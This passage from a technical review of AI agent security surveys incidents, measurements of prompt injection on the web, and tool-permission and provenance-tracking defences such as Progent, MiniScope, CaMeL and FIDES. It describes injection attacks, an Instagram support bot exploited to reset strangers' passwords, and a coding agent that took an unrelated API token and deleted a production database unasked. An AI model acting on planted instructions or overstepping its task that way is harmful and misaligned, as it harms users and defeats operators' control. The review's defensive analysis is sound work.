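A narrower tool would almost certainly have prevented the theft by this route. Sorting issues requires reading text and attaching labels, and an agent limited to those operations could at worst have mislabelled something. Cline described its set-up as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Careful permissions on GitHub made little difference once the agent could run commands on a machine connected to something more valuable.

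### Instagram account recovery

The Instagram attackers typed their instructions directly to an AI support tool that Meta had built for people locked out of their accounts. They named someone else's account and asked for help with an email address of their own, and SecurityWeek reports that this request was enough for the attack to work.

The tool could have a password reset link sent for an account, but the system behind it did not check that the address receiving the link belonged to the account's owner. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the missing check to a bug in a "separate code path" and maintains that the AI tool worked properly. Attackers who reset a password could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

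The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The record lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta treats its counts as upper bounds because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. The attackers could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta does not know what they viewed. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread on Telegram at the end of May, and that intruders briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

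Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved. Meta promised to add the missing check before relaunching the tool.

Meta's defence of the AI tool is correct in a narrow sense, since nobody needed a clever prompt to defeat the model. But the tool acted as a confused deputy, because no software checked whether the stranger was allowed to make the request. If the reset service had accepted only the email address already on file, these takeovers would have failed whatever the attacker typed and however the model replied. With that limit, people who have lost access to their old email would need another way to prove their identity.

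### A deletion with no attacker

PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its context contained no hostile instruction, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

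A report in the AI Incident Database describes an agent that ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched the code and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. The models in ToolPrivBench responded similarly to errors, by turning to a more powerful tool.

The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. In Railway's write-up of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request and deleted the volume immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone. The disruption lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware quotes a 27 April post in which the founder of PocketOS announced that Railway had recovered the data.

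Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company extended the delay to its API and to backups. It also plans to make each token's scope clearer. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token in the product gave it more access than the work required.

A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database. Removing a deletion tool from the agent's list would have achieved less, because the agent wrote its own request to the API. An agent that can read files and run commands effectively has every credential stored on the machine. Abdelwahab recommends instead an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The post says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but for the same reason, that is true only if the agent has no other way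 to reach Railway.

The 48-hour delay does not narrow the agent's permissions, but it would also have helped if the task had included deleting a volume and the agent had picked the wrong one. If a stranger's text had reached this agent, the same token would have been available for sabotage.

### How common planted instructions are

The best data on planted instructions come from public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They checked the matches, many by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

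Few of these instructions are meant to make an agent misuse a tool. Khodayari and colleagues used extra pages found through Shodan and Censys to assemble a larger set of 15,387 instructions, which they sorted by aim. An instruction could have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
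| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the operator's instructions | 13 |

The first row includes 157 attempts to make the system run a harmful command, such as deleting a database table. Many of the people who plant instructions are site owners trying to keep AI crawlers away from their content. In the web crawl, about 81 per cent of instructions came from the site's own operator and only 1.8 per cent from comments and other user posts, the closest equivalent to a stranger's support ticket. The rare attempts to extract data or run commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to private records and internal systems.

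Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scans of the same public archive. It found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and some attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. Malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Criminals have since shown interest in agents that can make payments. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

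SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed. That share is over a thousand times the share of web pages in the academic count. The two can't be compared directly, since agents may read one planted page many times and prompts can include emails and documents. False alarms could also explain much of the gap. In the academic crawl, only 43 per cent of the matching phrases were real instructions to a machine, and Google found that most simple matches were harmless.

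Both web studies probably miss instructions with unusual wording, and neither covers private email, support tickets or most social media. They also count pages regardless of how many agents visit them. The share of content read by agents in real use that contains hostile instructions remains unknown, as does the number of agents that have obeyed such instructions outside a test.

### Gaps in the public record

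Whether an incident becomes public has little to do with how common such incidents are. Meta had to notify state authorities because the attackers might have seen personal data. A company whose internal agent leaked a product plan would often have no such duty. The PocketOS deletion became widely known because of a social media post. Some victims may never find out, since an injected tool call can look like normal work in the logs. The lack of evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak is reassuring but does not prove that nobody did.

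The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents, because they don't give the total number of agents in use. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker present, a count that would be alarming among a thousand agents but reassuring among a hundred million.

Many of those who publish incidents also sell security products. Cyera offers a product for supervising agents, and Invariant Labs advertised its security scanner alongside both demonstrations. Such companies gain from a dramatic finding in a famous product, which may be why Microsoft, GitHub and WhatsApp appear so often. The companies responsible for the failures benefit from playing them down. Cline stressed that the unwanted software was harmless, and Railway's account of the deletion also promotes its safety features. Their technical admissions are more credible than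 their reassurances, because the admissions make them look worse.

Narrow scopes also look better in hindsight than they are. After an incident, it is easy to name the permission the agent should not have had, but incident reports don't record the legitimate work that the same restriction would have blocked.

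## Tests of limits on tools and arguments

Unlike incident reports, tests of defences can measure both the attacks a restriction stops and the legitimate work it blocks. The defences in this section all limit tool calls from outside the agent's model. They differ in what they check and in who decides what to allow.

### Five levels of privilege

An operator can narrow what an agent may do at five levels, from the tools it has to the permissions it passes on. Take the support agent while it works on ticket 512, which customer 88 opened. A policy for it might contain one rule at each level:

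| Level | Rule | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model receives definitions for reading tickets, looking up accounts, replying and writing the summary | Reading ticket 512 | Deleting ticket 512 |
| Calls at this step | The agent may write the summary only after the last ticket | Replying to ticket 512 | Writing a file while ticket 512 is open |
| Arguments | Lookups and replies must concern the customer who opened the ticket | Looking up customer 88 | Looking up customer 91 |
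| Returned data | A lookup returns only the plan and the renewal date | Customer 88's renewal date | Customer 88's home address |
| Inheritance by sub-agents | A sub-agent that drafts replies may read this ticket and do nothing else | Reading ticket 512 | Sending the draft |

Suppose the ticket asks when a subscription renews and also contains planted directions to fetch customer 91's record. The agent first looks up customer 88. This call passes the checks because the tool is visible, the step allows lookups, and the customer number matches the ticket's author. The accounts service then returns two fields. If the agent follows the planted directions and tries to look up customer 91, the call passes the first two checks, but the customer number doesn't match the author's, so the host returns an error.

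The argument check has to take the ticket author's number from the ticketing system rather than from the model, because the planted text could influence the model's output.

Many agents have limits only on which tools they can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks. The frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, 9 of 35 participants controlled both the data and the tools their agents could use.

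### Rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a policy language that covers the second and third levels. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. It also specifies what follows a refusal: the software can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error. In simplified form, the support agent's lookup rule would be:

allow look_up_account when customer = 88; otherwise return an error

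The software checks each call without using a model. It collects the rules for that tool and first tests the rules that forbid calls. It then looks for a rule that allows the call, and refuses the call if it finds none.

No operator can write new rules for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. This policy is enough when the request states the whole task, but often the request doesn't. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which reaches the agent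 as email text, just as Alice's list did.

Progent therefore treats each later change to the policy as a proposal. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent tests this with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the change only narrows the policy, as when the agent learns the user's Slack name and the policy limits messages to that name. Adding permission to forward email would widen the policy, so it needs approval, either from a person or under rules set in advance.

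On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated offices and banks, Progent cut the attack success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. A cruder defence picks a set of tools for the task and ignores their arguments, so it can only remove a tool or allow every use of it. It let through more attacks than Progent, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

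In these tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every proposed widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore shows how well the model wrote policies, but doesn't test the solver's guarantee, which matters only if somebody sometimes refuses a widening. The rate on AgentDojo was 2.5 per cent with the first policy alone, and zero when a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every widening.

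Many attacks succeed against GPT-4o, an old model, so a defence has plenty to prevent. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. The absolute reduction would be even smaller for the most robust models of 2026, but it would come from a check that does not depend on the agent's own resistance.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to an earlier version of Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies, and a model that writes them may follow malicious instructions in a tool's output. The solver largely answers the second objection, since a manipulated model can propose a wider policy but cannot put it into effect. The solver can't correct an initial policy that is too broad, because it only compares new rules with old ones and has no information about what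 the task needs.

### Permissions derived from the task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model choose the permissions. Their software starts from the scopes that a service such as Gmail already offers under OAuth, each of which permits a set of API methods. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver picks the scopes:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that every call in the plan falls under at least one chosen scope

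Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v permits. Taking the narrowest scope for each call may not minimize the total cost when scopes overlap. Suppose a plan has two calls, each with a separate narrow scope that permits six methods, and a third scope covers both calls and permits ten. The two narrow scopes have a total cost of 12, so the solver picks the third. Overlap is common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of its scopes.

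MiniScope then requires the user's approval for any scope the agent doesn't yet have. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call against the approved scopes. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan requires permission to delete messages, which the user can refuse.

When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models of late 2025 found the smallest set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. When the commercial models erred, they usually granted too much access. These results look worse than Progent's but aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues count any excess access as an error, whereas Shi and colleagues count only successful attacks.

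The solver also found excess permissions in six connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting emails, which the connector was only supposed to read.

MiniScope added between 1 and 6 per cent to the agent's running time. Zhu and colleagues show that the permissions are small, but they did not measure how many attacks this stops.

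Which set of scopes is "smallest" also depends on how size is defined. Two sets may both suffice for a task while each permits something that the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles any remaining choice with its cost model, without discussing whether there is only one best answer. Counting the methods each set permits is a rough way to choose. For example, one Google Calendar scope covers public events and another covers the user's own, but MiniScope treats them as equivalent because both permit the same methods.

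MiniScope's guarantee does not cover what an agent does within a permitted scope. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only a call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes cannot close this gap, because the right arguments often depend on values that nobody has until the task is under way. In their alternative, PAuth, the user's task itself is the authorisation, and each service works out from it which call to expect. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase derives this call:

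transfer(from: the user, to: Citi, amount: Citi balance ÷ 4)

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. Chase refuses a payment of $101, or of $100 to anybody else, unless the user approves the change.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 hostile calls that changed values, swapped tools or skipped conditions. PAuth allowed every task and blocked every hostile call. It could still wrongly refuse up to about 3 per cent of similar tasks, because 100 tasks are too few to rule out a rate that low.

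The main drawback is that every service has to take part and run a language model to translate the task. The researchers also assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. A request to "answer the simple tickets" does not determine a list of calls. A mail service might infer from it that each reply must go to a ticket's author, but not what the reply should contain.

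Some abuse is possible even within the tightest of these limits. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices, and removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing. The support agent could falsely promise the ticket's author a refund, and the reply would pass every check in the table above. The operator could restrict replies to fixed templates, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

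### Hiding tools until a step needs them

The simplest way to prevent a tool call is to withhold the tool from the agent. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) chooses which tools are available at each step. Before deployment, the software reads the agent's code and runs test prompts to identify its tools. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7 per cent of the tools and listed none that did not exist. By default, it labels tools that change something high-risk and tools that only read low-risk.

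While the agent runs, it proposes one or more calls, and the proposal determines which tools it may use:

| Proposed calls | Tools available at this step |
|---|---|
| All low-risk | Every low-risk tool |
| All high-risk | Only the tools proposed |
| A mixture | Every low-risk tool; high-risk calls wait for a later step |

A second model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call on the basis of a short summary of the task's progress.

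The filter alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent that proposes only a payment, since the middle row makes the payment tool available. The judge has to refuse the call, so AgenTRIM's protection depends on a model's judgement and on a summary derived partly from tool outputs that an attacker may have written. The default labels leave another gap, because a tool that fetches web pages counts as low-risk even though it can leak data.

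On AgentDojo, Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks with their defence than with any of the benchmark's built-in defences, and more completed tasks than with no defence. They credit the increase in completed tasks to breaking tasks into short steps. They also report better task completion than Progent, but they took Progent's figures from its own paper, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in set-up.

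Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a fixed rule where AgenTRIM has a judge. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, each tool has a written contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorisation it needs. Sending an email might require the fact "recipient confirmed". The software searches for the chain of tools that reaches the user's goal with the lowest score:

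score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

Each tool adds 1 plus λ times its risk to a chain's score, and the chain with the lowest score wins. The risk is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for actions such as payments or deletions. The operator sets λ according to how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid risk. A safe chain beats a shorter one containing a single high-risk tool when λ is greater than the difference in length divided by 4. For example, a safe chain with four extra steps wins when λ exceeds 1.

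The software gives the agent only the next tool or tools on the best chain, leaving out any that lack authorisation. If a trusted step, such as asking the user to confirm a recipient, can supply what is missing, the software offers that step first. Otherwise, it withholds the risky tool and asks for help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. Their test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was available.

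| Which tools the agent gets | Risky tools per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose required facts are present | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next on the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

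With λ at 0.5, the software favoured short chains through risky tools, then withheld those tools for lack of authorisation. This blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. With λ at 2, it took the longer route through the authorising step and blocked none of these tasks. An operator who sets λ badly would see the agent fail at ordinary work and might switch the protection off.

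Without risk and authorisation checks, planted instructions led each of seven real models to make a high-risk call in 25 per cent of trials. With causal gating, the rate was zero for all seven, but the models processed about 17 per cent more text per task.

The zeros follow almost by definition, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. It remains uncertain whether operators can write correct contracts for real tools. Iyer and Babu found that the defence fails if an attacker's text can create an authorisation. In their benchmark, the step that reads an email can establish approval to delete it, but only if the approval comes from verified metadata or the user's own action. A real mail product would need software that reliably enforces that condition. The method also doesn't restrict arguments, so it sets no limit on the amount once a payment tool is available.

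### What each enforcement point can check

An enforcement point is a place in ordinary software, outside the model, that allows or refuses a tool call. Progent's is between the agent and its tools, where it has the tool's name and arguments but no view of what the tool's program does next. An MCP server may receive a harmless-looking request and turn it into a database command that deletes a table. Ma and colleagues, whose survey found that most database servers request excess authority, compare five places where software might catch that command:

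| Enforcement point | Can identify the server that sent the command | Can read the SQL command | Can block it from outside the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP connection | No | No | No |
| Wrapper inside the server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Database proxy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operating system's access controls | Yes | No | Yes |

The proxy and the database can't tell servers apart when several log in with the same account, which is a common arrangement. Their system, MAP, adds the missing ability to the last row. It runs in the core of the operating system, where it can identify the running program, or process, that sends a message, and read the SQL inside. The operator gives each process a ceiling on a scale that runs from read-only through write to administration. For a process p and a database message m, the rule is:

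allow(p, m) if and only if class(m) ≤ ceiling(p)

A reporting server limited to read-only commands can read rows but not delete a table, even if it logs in with an administrator's password. The database still runs its own checks on any command that this limit allows.

MAP correctly allowed or blocked each of eight SQL operations under each of three ceilings. Ma and colleagues also ran it with the 123 servers from their survey that they could get working. It allowed the legitimate operations they tried and blocked operations above the ceiling before they reached the database. It also blocked the injected table deletion that they had demonstrated on a reporting server.

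MAP added 28 microseconds, or 4.4 per cent, to the average query, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to write a call. The slowest queries were delayed more, with latency at the 99th percentile rising by 725 microseconds, or 39.6 per cent. Median throughput fell by 13.6 per cent, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second, which would matter for a busy database.

The 123 servers ran smoothly, but this is less impressive because Ma and colleagues set each ceiling by reading the server's code. An operator without the time for that would have to guess, although MAP has a mode that records what it would refuse without blocking it. MAP treats any command it doesn't recognise as an administrative command, which is cautious but could block legitimate queries. It also passes on database traffic in formats it can't decode, leaving the database's own permissions as the only check.

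MAP's three classes also give only coarse control. A read-only server can read every table its account can open, so MAP would not stop the support agent from looking up the wrong customer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a separate, minimal database account for each server remains a strong alternative, and such an account can also exclude particular tables. MAP is most useful where operators have not set up such accounts.

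### Permissions that are harmless singly

Each check so far concerns one call or one server, but the support agent's ability to read accounts is dangerous mainly because it can also send email. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds such combinations into the definition of a scope, which has four parts: permitted resources R, action types A, classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's scope is:

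(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both its own scope and its caller's, and it inherits every prohibition from either. Its permissions therefore never exceed the caller's. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* likewise uses both a limit on each role's permissions and a list of forbidden combinations.

Choosing which pairs to forbid is difficult. A rule against reading an account and then sending an email would stop the support agent from doing its job. The operator would need narrower types, such as "read a renewal date" and "reply to the ticket's author". *Bounded Agents* concedes that coarse types make enforcement looser.

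The starting scope also has to come from a trusted source. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software for a coding agent limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the code repository, so a hostile comment in the code can't raise the limit. When the agent later delegates a subtask, it proposes how much authority to give the sub-agent, but the sub-agent can receive only authority within that limit.

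Agents can also combine permissions without delegating anything. Suppose the support agent writes its summaries to a shared folder, and a finance agent reads that folder and can issue refunds. A reviewer who checked each agent separately might approve both and miss that a stranger's ticket could influence a refund.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such links before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions span enough of the organisation. For two resources, the span is:

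d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit of the organisation that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. If the smallest unit containing both a support file and a finance record is the whole company, D is 0 and d is at least 0.5. For two files within the support department, one level down, d is between 0.125 and 0.25. A threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 would therefore flag the first link and ignore the second. An agent's effective reach then includes everything that the agents along its arrows can do.

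This gives reviewers a list of combinations to examine, though an arrow shows only that influence is possible. Parisel illustrates the theory with a worked example but does not test it on a company's real agents, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Permissions can also accumulate over time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole life. If an employee lets the support agent open billing records for one disputed invoice and nobody withdraws the permission, every later call to those records will pass the authorisation check.

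### Human approval as a fallback

When fixed rules don't determine whether a call is legitimate, most of these systems ask a person. Refusing the call would be safer but less flexible. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent could clear its context and get a fresh policy for each new request, which is secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned. One developer interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

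Products differ in when they request the user's approval. Zhu and colleagues found in late 2025 that Claude requested approval for every call to a custom MCP server, while the coding agent Codex requested it only for high-risk actions such as network access. ChatGPT and Claude requested permissions for Gmail or Slack once, when the user connected the account.

The new designs are meant to ask users for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 per cent of policy updates widened the policy and needed approval. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests from several kinds of user. The software asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of them, depending on how freely the user granted lasting permission. With PAuth, a user reviews the task once instead of each call, which means far fewer reviews for the 26 of its 100 test tasks that needed at least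 five calls.

These figures show how often software would interrupt people, but they don't measure how often people approve by habit. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls and end up switching on automatic approval. This is plausible, and the researchers behind the GitHub demonstration similarly suspect that many developers choose "always allow", but neither group measured it. Zhu and colleagues' users were simulated, and the careful reviewer in Progent's tests followed a rule never to grant unrestricted payments or accept a malicious address. The zero per cent success rate in that test therefore shows what approval could achieve with an attentive person, and can't be used to predict how a tired one would do.

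The harm a careless approval can do depends on the system's design. With Progent, accepting every proposal raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from zero to 1.0 per cent, because the model that writes the policies rarely proposed the permissions an attacker wanted. Attacks aimed at that model raised the rate only slightly further. With MiniScope, once a hijacked plan triggers a request for a new scope, the user's answer is the main barrier. If the user chooses "always allow" for deleting emails, that permission also applies in every later session, including those in which the request comes from a stranger's message.

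## Tests of designs that track where data came from

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to email the finance team a list of refunds owed to customers, with the bank details from their tickets. The operator permits the agent to send email only to finance. One ticket, written by a stranger, contains text that leads the model to put its sender's account number beside another customer's name. The tool, recipient and message format are all permitted, so limits on tools and arguments let the email through, and finance pays the wrong person. If the operator permits several recipients, hostile text can also determine which of them receives a confidential contract.

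Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which an attacker supplies false information instead of instructions. In one example, a user asks for a summary of recent news by email, and a phishing link from a malicious web page ends up in the message. The user wanted that tool call, so checking the call alone does not reveal the problem. Software can catch it only with a record that the link came from the web. Provenance tracking keeps such a record for each piece of data, so that untrusted data cannot determine a sensitive action.

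### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The designs in this section build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing an agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, because its developer must assume that an attacker could take it over at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between the two models.

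If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as VAR2 and shows to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything. The privileged model may receive the quarantined model's output only when the controller can verify it, for example when it must be one of a few fixed categories.

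Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also trick users into pasting hostile text into their own requests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract both. A hostile sentence in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the address, then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

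### Labels on every value

Google DeepMind's answer, published in 2025, was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its lead author, Debenedetti, had also led the work on AgentDojo. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before anything untrusted arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records which values each new value depends on. For Bob's document, the record would look roughly like this:

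| Step in the program | Result | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Notes | The notes file |
| Extract the document's name | Name | The notes file |
| Extract Bob's address | Address | The notes file |
| Fetch the document | Document | The user's file store, and the notes file through the name |
| Send the document to the address | Email | The interpreter checks both labels before it sends |

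The quarantined model does the two extractions, and its output must fit a stated type, such as an email address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that each value has a label listing its sources and its readers, the people entitled to see it. If the notes contain a false address, the program still runs as written until the last step, when the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. The interpreter allows an address that is already trusted under the user's policy, and it can ask the user to approve a message to an unknown one. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, the list of readers matters because Bob may not be entitled to see the file that the program then fetches.

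The division also benefits privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that runs the larger model then never receives the user's documents.

No AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o, and CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of the ordinary tasks, according to published results cited in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own run, an undefended agent on the same model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks, and 57.7 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so it would cost nearly three times as much to run.

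*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a rerun of CaMeL's published code through an adapter. Again no attack succeeded in 629 attempts, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent), against 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter may account for some of the difference from the 53.6 per cent originally reported for CaMeL.

CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is limited evidence that it is secure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a sanitiser, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result. The sanitiser offers no guarantee, yet with GPT-4o it also stopped every AgentDojo attack, and the agent completed 74.1 per cent of tasks. The researchers conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. The better reason to trust CaMeL is the argument for its design, which holds however an attacker words the text, provided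 the design's assumptions are true.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a program in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, nobody can list the necessary calls before reading the tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual loop, in which the model picks one call at a time, and adds labels.

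A label in FIDES has two parts. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other is the set R of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

For instance, customers 88 and 91 may each read only their own record, while support staff may read both. Only support staff may read a text based on both records, so the agent cannot send it to either customer.

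Two rules then govern tool calls. A call with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose both the call and its arguments from trusted data. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. The operator can loosen the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring that a message's recipient come from trusted data but allowing its body to depend on a web search.

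An ordinary agent would soon be stuck under these rules, because the first untrusted email it read would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a value under a name, as in the two-model pattern, but only if adding the value to the context would worsen the context's label. When the plan depends on hidden text, a quarantined model can give a restricted answer to a question about that text. For example, if a user wants a calendar event for any meeting request among three emails, the planner needs only a yes or no to decide its next step. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so the operator's policy can let the planner see it.

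Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding values mainly lets the agent finish more of its work:

| Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
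|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the rules let many of its tools run on untrusted data, so they don't hinder an ordinary agent, and because GPT-4o often misused the hidden values. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because several tasks there require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

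In these tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This made labeling easier than it would be for an operator, who has no list of where future attacks will appear.

### Asking the user when untrusted data reaches a sensitive call

Kim and colleagues built Prompt Flow Integrity, which refers more of these decisions to the user. It also separates a trusted agent from an untrusted one and gives each its own access token. The trusted agent's token covers everything the user has allowed, while the untrusted agent's covers only public or harmless resources, such as web search. An attacker therefore gains little from even a successful injection into the untrusted agent.

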